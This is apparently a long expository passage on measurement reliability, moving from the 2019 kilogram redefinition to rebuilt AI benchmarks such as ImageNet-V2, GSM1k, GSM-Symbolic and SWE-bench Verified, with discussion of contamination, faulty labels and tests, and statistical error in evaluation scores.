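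That last comparison is too favourable to the cylinder. The figure of 5 µg leaves out any change in the cylinder's own mass, because the cylinder was exactly one kilogram by definition. Its copies had diverged from it by several times that amount. The cylinder was better for keeping the kilogram the same from one year to the next, but nobody could tell how much its mass had changed since 1889.

The German error is the best evidence for the other reading, that this is an orderly transition in which metrologists can already find faults that a single object could not reveal. They never explained why the old cylinder and its copies had diverged, because weighing them showed only a difference and left little to investigate. The German result came from separate measurements of volume, atomic spacing and surface, which others could repeat one at a time. The disagreement with Canada gave the German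 laboratory a reason to check them, and within a few years it had found a mistake of 14 µg, smaller than the divergence that had gone unexplained for a century.

On balance, the second reading fits the evidence better, though the experiments have yet to show the reproducibility that CCM wants. Metal weights still hold a value from year to year better than the experiments do, and CCM uses them for that purpose. The commissioners of 1841 gave up on natural standards altogether after finding faults in one pendulum experiment. CCM kept the new definition despite a comparable disagreement between eight experiments, but it did not let calibrations depend on a single realisation until the laboratories had more time to find their errors.

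The 2019 redefinition of the kilogram took a risk that the keepers of the metre had avoided. Light became the standard of length only after decades of comparison with the bar, but the kilogram was redefined while its best experiments still disagreed. The metal working standards made this tolerable. Had BIPM retired all its metal cylinders in 2019, different countries would have supplied slightly different kilograms, and laboratories would have found the cause much harder to trace.

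Metal weights will remain in everyday use whatever CCM decides. In Japan, the national cylinder calibrates a set of weights from 1 milligram to 20 kilograms. Those weights calibrate a second set, which calibrates the standards that local governments use to inspect shop scales. An error of 12 µg in a kilogram is too small to matter when weighing goods in a shop.

Metal weights are less accurate for very small masses, because each step down from the kilogram adds uncertainty. Stock and colleagues put the total uncertainty at around 0.1% for masses of 1 milligram and below, enough to matter in research on medicines. Several laboratories are building miniature Kibble balances to measure such masses directly, so the new definition may first improve on metal weights at this scale.

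## Image and arithmetic tests rebuilt from their published recipes

The Act of 1824 set out a procedure for recreating the standard yard if it was lost. Two teams of AI researchers have since tried to recreate tests in much the same way. In 2019 one team collected new photographs by the method used to build ImageNet, a test of image recognition. In 2024 another commissioned new problems to match GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Both teams had an advantage over the commissioners of 1841 because the original tests still existed, and they could test the same models on both versions.

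In both cases, many models scored lower on the new version. The new items may have been harder, which would mean the rebuild didn't match the original test. Or the models may have overfitted the old items, becoming better at those particular items than at the skill they were meant to test. Contamination can cause overfitting, but so can repeated use. Developers who try hundreds of designs and keep whichever scores best on a test may end up with one that is overfitted to it, even if no model trained on its items.

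### Rebuilding ImageNet

ImageNet's standard test has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" and "throne". A model gets a photograph right if its first guess matches the label. ImageNet's makers collected candidate photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and other sources. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to pick out the ones that matched each class.

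Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed the same steps. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals and showed workers these photographs in grids of 48, with a definition of the class. At least ten workers judged each image. The share who selected an image, or its selection frequency, is a rough guide to how easy it is to recognise.

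The team mixed some of the original images into the grids, so that the same workers rated both. For each class they then drew ten new images to match the selection frequencies of the originals. If 40% of the original goldfish images had frequencies between 60% and 80%, four of the ten new ones came from that range. The team also checked the images and removed any with wrong labels. The result was ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 images.

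Scores fell by an average of 11.8 points. The table lists six of the models, with their ranks in brackets. The last is a method older than deep neural networks.

| Model | Original images | Rebuilt set |
|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% (1st) | 72.2% (3rd) |
| NASNet | 82.5% (4th) | 72.2% (1st) |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% (21st) | 67.0% (21st) |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% (43rd) | 61.9% (44th) |
| AlexNet | 56.5% (64th) | 44.0% (64th) |
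| Fisher vectors | 35.1% (65th) | 24.1% (65th) |

The order hardly changed, and the scores lie close to a straight line:

new score ≈ 1.11 × old score − 20.2

A lead of 10 points on the old images therefore became a lead of about 11 on the new ones. But scores were much lower on the new images. Allowed five guesses per image, the best model of 2018 scored 90% on the rebuilt set, about the same as the winner of ImageNet's annual competition in 2013, so the drop was equal to roughly five years of progress.

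### Overfitting or harder photographs

Recht and colleagues divided the fall into three parts:

fall = overfitting to the old images + extra difficulty of the new ones + chance

With 10,000 images, chance accounts for only about one point either way. To tell whether overfitting or harder photographs explained the drop, the team compared models of different ages. If overfitting were the cause, the later and better models should have lost more, because researchers had spent more years tuning their designs on the same images by the time those models appeared. But they lost slightly less, and even the old Fisher-vector method lost 11 points. The team concluded that the new photographs were harder.

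They could also change the difficulty. From the same pool of candidates they built a second set, using only images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and scores fell by just 3.2 points. A third set, made of the ten most-selected images in each class, raised scores by 2.1 points. The choice of filter moved the average score by 14 points, as large as the gap between the best and worst of the networks that came after AlexNet.

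This was puzzling because the matched set should have been slightly easier, with an average selection frequency of 73%, against 71% for the originals.

### Photographs chosen for lucky votes

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the fall in accuracy to the way images were matched by selection frequency. Ten votes give only an estimate of how many people would select an image. If two images have the same estimate, the one from the poorer pool would probably be selected by fewer people.

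An invented example shows why. Suppose workers select good photographs 90% of the time and poor ones 60% of the time. Of the original images, which have already passed a filter, 80% are good, compared with 20% of the raw Flickr candidates. Among images that exactly eight of ten workers selected, new workers would select those from the original set about 86% of the time and those from Flickr about 69% of the time, because most of the Flickr images with eight votes are poor ones that received more votes than usual by chance.

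More votes per image reduce the problem, but no finite number eliminates it. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, a set matched on *n* votes per image behaves like a blend in which a share *n*/(*n* + *k*) is as intended and the rest is like the unfiltered pool. The value of *k* depends on how widely image quality varies. With *k* = 4 and ten votes per image, 29% of the set would be no better than the unfiltered pool.

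Recht's team had used the same votes to choose the images and to confirm the match, so their check could not reveal the error. In the same way, Kater could not have found his mistake about the air by checking that his measurements agreed. Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes per image and found an average selection frequency of 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the rebuilt set. They also repeated the matching on the 2019 data with five votes per image instead of ten, and the fall in scores grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if their explanation is right.

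They then estimated what the models would have scored if the true selection frequencies had matched. The fall shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points. The bias therefore explains about 8.1 points, or roughly 70% of the fall.

The correction also weakened the case against overfitting. The slope of the line dropped to 1.01 ± 0.09, so it is no longer clear that better models lost less, though there is still no sign that they lost more. But the results would look the same if overfitting had raised every model's old score by the same two or three points.

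A cleaner test would use unseen items from the original pool. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, comes close to allowing this. Its makers published 10,000 test images and lost another 50,000. *Cold Case* (2019) describes how researchers reconstructed all 60,000 from the source archive. They could check their recipe against the 10,000 surviving images, while the researchers who rebuilt ImageNet could not compare image by image. Engstrom and colleagues count the MNIST reconstruction among the rebuilds that found little evidence of overfitting from repeated use.

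### Wrong and missing labels

Later work has found that some photographs seem "harder" only because the answer key is faulty. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) examined photographs that show several things. If the official label is "desk", a model that answers "computer mouse" is marked wrong even when both are visible. An earlier hand check had found several valid labels in 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the rebuilt ones. When Anzaku and colleagues gave 315 models as many guesses as each image had valid labels, the accuracy gap between the two sets narrowed substantially. This explanation may overlap with the previous one, since workers may be less likely to select a cluttered photograph.

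Other labels are wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues re-examined all 50,000 original images for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and found that about 12% of the labels were incorrect. They estimated that at least 436 of the 10,000 labels in the rebuilt set were also wrong, even though the 2019 team had checked the set by hand.

Figures from *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) allow an estimate of how much this matters. Guo ran 66 image classifiers on both sets. All of them missed 1,892 of the original images (3.8%) and 726 of the rebuilt ones (7.3%). Human relabelling showed that about 61% of the first group and 67% of the second had wrong labels. Mislabelled images that every classifier missed therefore made up about 2.3% of the original set and 4.8% of the rebuilt one, a difference of 2.5 points, or about a fifth of the fall. This estimate is rough because different people relabelled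 the two sets under different rules. It also probably overlaps with the effect of selection bias, since workers seldom select an image that does not show the class.

### Rewriting GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, modelled their work on the ImageNet study. They worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies training and test data, and spent about $180,000 on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote an original one with that many steps, without help from a language model. In one of the new problems, a street musician breaks three guitar strings a week at $3 each, and the solver must find the cost over a year.

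A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 remained after this check and 1,375 passed a final audit. The team then removed more problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because models find big numbers harder.

They checked the match in three ways:

- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.
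- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 new ones.
- Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both.

The first check is good evidence that the problems look alike, but the others are weaker. The timed comparison used 14 people, too few to detect a difference of a few per cent, and most of the falls in question are about that size. The largest version of GPT-2, one of the two models, solved only 0.9% of the old problems and 0.7% of the new ones, so its score could hardly fall. If anything, the new set may be slightly easier, since removing problems on which two people disagreed tends to remove hard ones.

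### Which models fell

Yi-6B-Chat fell the most, by 8.0 points, from 43.7% to 35.7%. A fall of less than about three points in a single model could be due to chance, so averages over a family of models are more informative. The table gives these averages for two prompts. The standard prompt opens with five worked examples from GSM8K's training problems, and the alternative uses examples from elsewhere.

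| Model family | Models | Average change, standard prompt | Average change, alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 6 | −3.8 | −2.3 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | −3.5 | −0.3 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | 10 | −2.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini | 4 | +0.7 | −0.9 |
| Claude | 4 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the general pattern was the same under both prompts. That holds for Phi and, more weakly, for Mistral, but Llama 3's drop almost disappears. Examples from GSM8K may have helped some models more on GSM8K's own problems than on imitations of them.

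Harder problems cannot easily explain why some models fell and others with similar scores did not. Math-Shepherd, a small model specialised in mathematics, scored 82.6% on GSM8K, and Claude 3 Opus scored 80.2%. On the new problems, Math-Shepherd dropped to 75.4% while Claude rose to 82.4%. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, by contrast, nearly every model lost about the same amount.

However, the new problems could differ from the old ones in a way that affects only some models. *Excess Separability* (2026) argues that memorisation, imperfect matching, or familiarity with GSM8K's style could each explain the gap equally well. It proposes training a program to tell the two sets apart by features unrelated to memorisation. If the program does no better than guessing, the matching worked.

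### Evidence of contamination in GSM8K

A model that has memorised a text should give it a high probability. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the probability per character that each model gave to GSM8K's test problems, and compared it with how far the model's score fell on GSM1k. Models that gave the GSM8K problems higher probabilities tended to fall further. The strength of this link is unclear, because the paper reports 0.36 as the rank correlation in one place and as its square in others, which would make the correlation 0.6. The reported p-value of 0.03 fits a correlation of 0.36 if the comparison covered a few dozen models. In that case, the probabilities account for only about 13% of the variation in how models rank by the size of their fall.

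Several models do not fit the pattern. The base version of Mixtral-8x22B gave the old problems the lowest probability of any model tested, and its instruction-trained version gave them the highest, yet their scores fell by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd's score fell by 7.2 points, although it did not give the old problems an especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on artificial step-by-step solutions taught it GSM8K's reasoning without its wording. Developers may also have collected training data that resembles GSM8K, or released whichever version of a model scored best on it.

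A steady score does not show that a model is free of contamination either. GPT-4o scored 93.1% on the old problems and 92.9% on the new ones, but a model that can solve nearly all the new problems gains little from having seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation over the idea that the largest developers took more care to keep test problems out of their training data. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of overfitting, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one model.

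More recent results are consistent with this. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that a newer family of models, SDAR-Chat, scored 2 to 7 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used a different test of memorisation on four small open models. The test puts other problems from the same set before a problem and checks whether they make its text easier to predict. They usually do when the text is unfamiliar, so if prediction gets worse, the model may have memorised the text. Prediction got worse for 21% to 78% of GSM8K problems, depending on the model.

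As a control, the researchers redefined the arithmetic operations in the same problems, and the figure was 0% for every model. They took this to confirm that GSM8K had leaked. The result is strong evidence but not quite conclusive, because the extra problems also show the model how the unfamiliar operations work, which would make the text easier to predict regardless of any leak.

These findings make it likely that many models had memorised parts of GSM8K, but they do not show how much of any one model's fall in score was due to memorisation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of faults in AI testing, adds that nobody can guarantee that GSM1k was new to every model. Zhang and colleagues had to send the problems to companies such as OpenAI to test those companies' models. They kept the set off the internet at first but promised to publish it by June 2025, after which it could leak like any other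 frozen benchmark.

### Absolute scores and rankings

The ImageNet rebuild failed to reproduce the old scores but reproduced the old ranking almost perfectly. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this can happen. Suppose each AI system has a skill *s*, and the difficulty of the images has average *μ* and spread *σ*. Then

score = Φ((*s* − *μ*)/√(*σ*² + 1))

where Φ is a rising curve that turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. Harder images raise *μ* and lower every score, but the order depends only on *s*. Contamination breaks this rule, because it gives each model its own bonus on the old items. That is how Math-Shepherd could lead Claude on GSM8K and trail it by seven points on GSM1k.

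Image classifiers have kept their ranking through much larger changes than rebuilding a test set. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes ImageNot, a collection of images made deliberately different from ImageNet, on which researchers retrained six well-known designs. The designs improved on one another by amounts similar to those on ImageNet. Guo found a similar stability when correcting labels on a sample from ImageNet-Hard, a set of images chosen because one model kept misclassifying them. Accepting additional labels raised the best model's score by 10.5 points, but about 95% of pairs of models stayed in the same order.

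Absolute scores can also change because of how answers are marked. A mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 18.7% on GSM8K with Zhang and colleagues' standard prompt and 76.0% with the alternative. Their marking program counted a correct answer as wrong if its format differed from the examples. Errors in the answer key matter most near the top of the scale, where they are hard to tell from a model's mistakes. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised items from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove such errors and found that leading models still failed some elementary word problems.

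A ranking is enough for choosing between two designs, but not for deciding whether a model is accurate enough for a hospital to use, or for measuring how far the field has come since last year. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems nevertheless calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks, because scores rarely carry over from one dataset to another.

The same essay warns that rankings have become less dependable for language models. In ImageNet's heyday, everyone trained on the same images. Language models train on different and often secret collections of web text, so one may beat another only because it was trained on more material like the test. The essay proposes giving every model the same practice material just before testing. This would make the comparison fairer, but it requires retraining each model, which outside testers often cannot do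 with the leading commercial ones.

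## Test questions generated by code from templates

GSM1k's hand-written problems were expensive, and they will lose much of their value if they leak. A program can generate new problems at almost no cost, as long as it can also compute the answers.

### How a template works

One GSM8K problem is about Sophie, who has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the solver must find how many balls were in the tube. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned this problem into a template by replacing its details with variables:

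- Sophie's name comes from a list, and the child can be a nephew, cousin or brother.
- The numbers of blocks, animals and rings each lie between 5 and 100.
- The number of balls lies between 85 and 200.
- The total is the sum of all four numbers.

A program picks a value for each variable. If it picks 40 blocks, 12 animals, 23 rings and 90 balls, it prints a question with a total of 165 toys and stores 90 as the answer. The ranges allow about 100 million combinations of numbers.

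The computer calculates these random-looking choices from a starting number called a seed. The same code with the same seed always produces the same questions, as long as nobody changes the software that draws the numbers. Two laboratories can therefore recreate a test exactly, whereas they could repeat a pendulum measurement only approximately.

The same program generates new questions when given a new seed. A tester can pick the seed after developers have finished training their models, so those questions are very unlikely to be in any model's training data. Reusing a seed reproduces the questions exactly, but a model's answers may still vary from run to run.

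### What happened with GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions. They checked that each template gave the right answer for the original numbers, read ten generated examples per template, and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved.

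They released the results in October 2024. Scores varied between sets by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, and most models scored lower on the new questions than on the originals. Changing the names made little difference, but changing the numbers lowered scores. Gemma scored 87% on the original problems, 88.6% with new names, 83.1% with new numbers and 79.1% with both. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning.

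ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* objected that some variation in scores is to be expected. A model that can solve 80% of such problems will not solve exactly 80 in every hundred, just as a hundred coin tosses do not always give 50 heads. The table compares the standard deviation of the observed scores, in percentage points, with the one that chance alone would produce if each set contained 100 unrelated questions.

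| Model | Original 100 problems | Average of 50 new sets | Observed spread | Spread expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 74.6% | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The observed spread is smaller in every row because all 50 sets use the same templates and so contain the same mixture of easy and hard problems. A 15-point gap between Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst results is also unsurprising, because the best and worst of 50 random results are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which is 15 points for this model.

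The fall in average scores is harder to dismiss, but part of it comes from the ranges the numbers are drawn from. Sophie's tube held 14 balls in the original problem, and the template never produces fewer than 85. ICLR Blogposts tested two models on simple additions and used the results to estimate how often each would get all the arithmetic in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges that included the original numbers. The 4.5-point difference is close to the model's actual fall of 5.9 points, though the estimate covers only one template. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was under one point.

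Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the new questions had larger numbers across the whole test. They reran 20 of the models and accounted for the shared templates in their analysis. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change, and for four of those the change was no longer significant after adjusting for the larger numbers. The researchers found no explanation other than learned patterns for the drops in Gemma 2 9B's and Mathstral's scores. GSM-Symbolic may therefore have detected memorised solutions in a few models, but it does not support a general claim that language models cannot reason.

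GSM-Symbolic reported its largest drops in scores after adding a clause to each problem that was meant to be irrelevant. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days and mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Many models subtracted those five from the total. GPT-4o's score across the altered problems fell by 32 points.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this experiment with the same version of GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the questions, so the replication used extra clauses written by an AI model. Scores fell by almost as much as in the original. A second AI model then removed every question whose extra clause might reasonably affect the answer, such as a clause saying that the price was different last month. On the 117 questions that remained, out of 945, scores fell by no more than two points,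 which could be due to chance.

The explanation is probably ambiguous wording rather than progress in the models, since the old GPT-4o also handled the clearer questions. The evidence is not conclusive, because 117 questions are too few to rule out a small effect and Apple's own clauses may have been less ambiguous than the new ones. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who generates tests, because a program will repeat a badly worded clause in every question that uses it.

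### Grid puzzles with a program that solves them

Code can also generate puzzles that involve little language. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation*, built a test called DRE-Bench from grids of numbers. A model sees pairs of grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other, then apply it to a new grid. In one task, the rule moves a shape up by between 1 and 30 squares.

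For each of the 36 tasks, people wrote two programs. One generates the starting grid from a seed, and the other applies the rule to that grid to get the answer. Yang and colleagues produced more than 3,000 puzzles at four levels and tested 11 models. The table gives the scores for four of the models.

| Model | Size, count and shape | Movement and symmetry | Sorting and planning | Physical concepts |
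|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 58.8% | 58.4% | 44.1% | 8.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 62.5% | 58.9% | 28.9% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.9% | 62.8% | 35.6% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 0.0% |

Yang and colleagues describe the answers as 100% correct, which is true in the sense that they follow from the programmed rule. But the examples may not be enough to identify that rule. All four models scored zero on the thermal expansion tasks. Those tasks may be very hard, or another rule may fit the examples equally well, and the scores alone do not distinguish between the two.

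### Why more questions help only up to a point

Since a program can write questions without limit, it might seem that a tester could make a score as precise as anyone liked. The difficulty is that someone else might have written different templates for the same skill, with different ranges or marking rules. The uncertainty of a regenerated score therefore has two sources:

variance of score = variance between versions of the procedure + (item variance ÷ number of items)

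Variance is the square of the standard error, the typical size of a chance error. More items reduce only the item part.

GSM-Symbolic's results show how much this can matter. If Gemma 2 9B answered 100 unrelated questions, chance would give its score a standard error of 4.1 points, or a variance of about 16.5. The spread between the 50 sets, which differed only in names and numbers, accounts for 3.0² = 9 of this. The remaining 7.5 must come from the choice of the 100 original problems. Using all 50 sets divides the 9 by 50 but leaves the 7.5 as it was:

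√(7.5 + 9/50) ≈ 2.8 points

Using fifty times as many questions reduces the standard error only from 4.1 to 2.8 points. Treating all 5,000 questions as unrelated would have given 0.6. Even 2.8 is probably too low for a version written by another team, since the calculation varies the choice of problems but not the rules for setting ranges and marking answers.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a standard correction for questions that come in related groups. One of its examples is MGSM, which contains 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, and the correction raised it to 1.62.

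Many published results leave out such sources of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates noise that averaging can reduce from sensitivity to choices such as the prompt, the scoring method and the judge model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

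How much of this error matters depends on what the score is for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as guidance, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". The news site ExecutiveGov explains that benchmark accuracy is accuracy on one fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is accuracy across a broader population of similar questions. People who regenerate a test usually want generalized accuracy, so they need to include the uncertainty that comes from choosing the questions.

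### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose one model scores 70% and another 75%, each on its own random draw of 500 independent items. The standard error of a score *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/500), which is 2.05 points for the weaker model and 1.94 for the stronger. The standard error of the difference is

√(2.05² + 1.94²) ≈ 2.8 points

If the models were equally good, a gap of five points or more would still appear by chance about once in 13 comparisons.

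Now suppose both models answer the same 500 items. A draw with many hard questions lowers both scores, so part of the chance error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results on each item, Miller's formula gives

√(2.05² + 1.94² − 2 × 0.5 × 2.05 × 1.94) ≈ 2.0 points

A five-point gap would then arise by chance about once in 80 comparisons. With separate draws, the tester would need about 1,000 items for each model to reach the same precision.

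A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many thousands of pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference is usually about the same as the variance of one model's score. For two models with similar scores, that implies a correlation of about 0.5. Wang also recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results, because much of the remaining noise comes from a model's answers to the same question varying between attempts. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest difference that testers could reliably detect was 11 points when the models answered separately drawn questions and 8 when they answered the same ones. Averaging reduced it to between 2 and 4.

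Small differences between models' scores can mean little, even when the models take the same test. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for testing whether such differences are statistically significant, re-analysed a public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant.

A regenerable evaluation can compare models on identical items, as a frozen benchmark does, if everyone uses one draw for a whole round. The organiser keeps the seed secret until the models are ready, tests them all, and then publishes the seed so that others can check the work. The next round gets a new seed. Within a round, the frozen draw serves as a working standard, much as BIPM's metal cylinders do for laboratories that compare their kilograms. Sharing a draw also removes some of the variance between versions of the procedure, because an unusually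 hard version affects every model, though perhaps not equally. The organiser still has to keep the round short, since the items can leak as soon as anyone sends them to a company's model.

### The limits of templates

A template works only when a program can compute the answer. Programs can do this for arithmetic, movements on a grid and many logic puzzles, but no formula can determine whether a letter of condolence is tactful or whether medical advice is safe for a particular patient. AI models can write questions on such subjects, but there is no computed answer to check them against. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that people had to write both programs by hand for every task, which makes adding tasks slow.

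Changing the seed protects against memorised answers, but a model can still learn the template itself. The solution to every version of the toy problem is to add three numbers and subtract the sum from the total. A developer with the code could generate a million practice questions, and a model trained on them might do well on new questions from the template without getting better at other arithmetic.

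GSM-Symbolic contains some evidence that this can happen. In one experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models a problem with an irrelevant clause, preceded by eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause. Mistral 7B's score rose from 16.2% to 62.5%, well above the 44.5% it had scored on ordinary GSM8K problems. Gemma 2B's rose from 4.7% to 48.3%. Two stronger models hardly improved. But the models that improved had seen only eight examples, and a developer could train on far more.

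A secret template would be harder to practise on, but outsiders could not inspect its ranges, which partly determine what the test measures. On DRE-Bench, Claude 3.7 solved 95% of puzzles that moved a shape down and 44% of those that moved it to the right. Changing the mix of directions would change the score without changing the rule the model had to find. To make GSM-Symbolic harder, Mirzadeh and colleagues added two clauses to each problem, such as a further price reduction and a discount on large bills. GPT-4o's average fell from 94.9% to 88.0%, while Gemma 2 9B's fell from 79.1% to 41.8%. Adding clauses is useful when scores approach the maximum, but it also widened the gap between the two models from 16 points to 46.

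## Coding benchmarks: fixed tasks and newly collected tasks

Templates work only where a program can compute the answer. Software repair avoids this limit because programmers who fix a bug often write tests to confirm the fix, and the same tests can check a model's attempt. Programmers also report new bugs every day. AI researchers have used this material both for a frozen benchmark and for benchmarks that they keep supplying with new tasks, so the two approaches can be compared on the same kind of work.

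### How SWE-bench Verified works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users report faults there as "issues", and programmers propose fixes as "pull requests", which often include new tests. In each task, a model receives the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The model uses an agent program to open files, run commands and read the results, then submits a change to the code.

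Two sets of tests then check that change. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass after the fault is fixed. Tests in the second pass both before and after the fix, so a new failure means the model has broken something else. The model sees neither set, and its change must pass every test in both.

A test written for one programmer's fix may reject other good ones. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of a library that ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning in the exact words that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not read. To remove such tasks, OpenAI asked 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers judged each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious problem, which eliminated 68.3%. It published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.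 GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original SWE-bench.

### Faulty tests and remembered fixes

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, and OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting results. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

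OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue did not mention. One pull request, for example, had fixed three problems, but the task description included only one. These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked tasks that were hard for a strong model. Even if every task outside the audit was sound, though, the 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500.

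OpenAI first found evidence of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task came from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its hidden tests required a parameter that the issue did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed them. Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and the exact lines of the fix when given only the task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

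This shows that all three models had seen some of the fixes, but not how many, or how much this raised their scores. It also doesn't show that they had trained on the benchmark itself. The fixes are part of later versions of the projects, so a model could have learned them from the projects' own code, which would remain in the training data even if the developer removed every copy of SWE-bench.

Later scores strengthen the case. A model that solved every task except the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the results page of a company that tests models, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on 1 September. That is 485 of the 500 tasks, including at least 67 of the 82. Some of the 82 may have been more solvable than the engineers thought, since a good programmer can sometimes guess what a project would call a function. Otherwise, the model had most likely memorized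 the fixes. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer frozen benchmark in which it found much less contamination, but withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. In one, The Decoder reported, the instructions called for a single space but the hidden test required two. Other tests were so weak that incomplete fixes passed.

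Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests may be too strict or too lax for judging someone else's solution. Any benchmark that draws its tasks from pull requests can have this problem, even if the tasks are new.

### One model, several scores

Even when the tasks are fixed, a model's score depends on the agent program used to run it. OpenAI pointed out in 2024 that GPT-4 had scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on an easier subset of SWE-bench, depending on the agent program.

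The program a model runs in affects scores less for recent models, but the effect has not disappeared. Vals AI lists GPT-5.5 at 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program whose only tool is a command line, and at 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. That gap is almost as large as the one between GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-5.2, which scored 75.8% in mini-SWE-agent. Time may explain part of the difference between the two programs, since GPT-5.5 took about seven minutes per task in mini-SWE-agent and less than two in Codex. Claude Opus 4.8 also scored higher in mini-SWE-agent (88.6%) than in Anthropic's Claude Code (85.8%).

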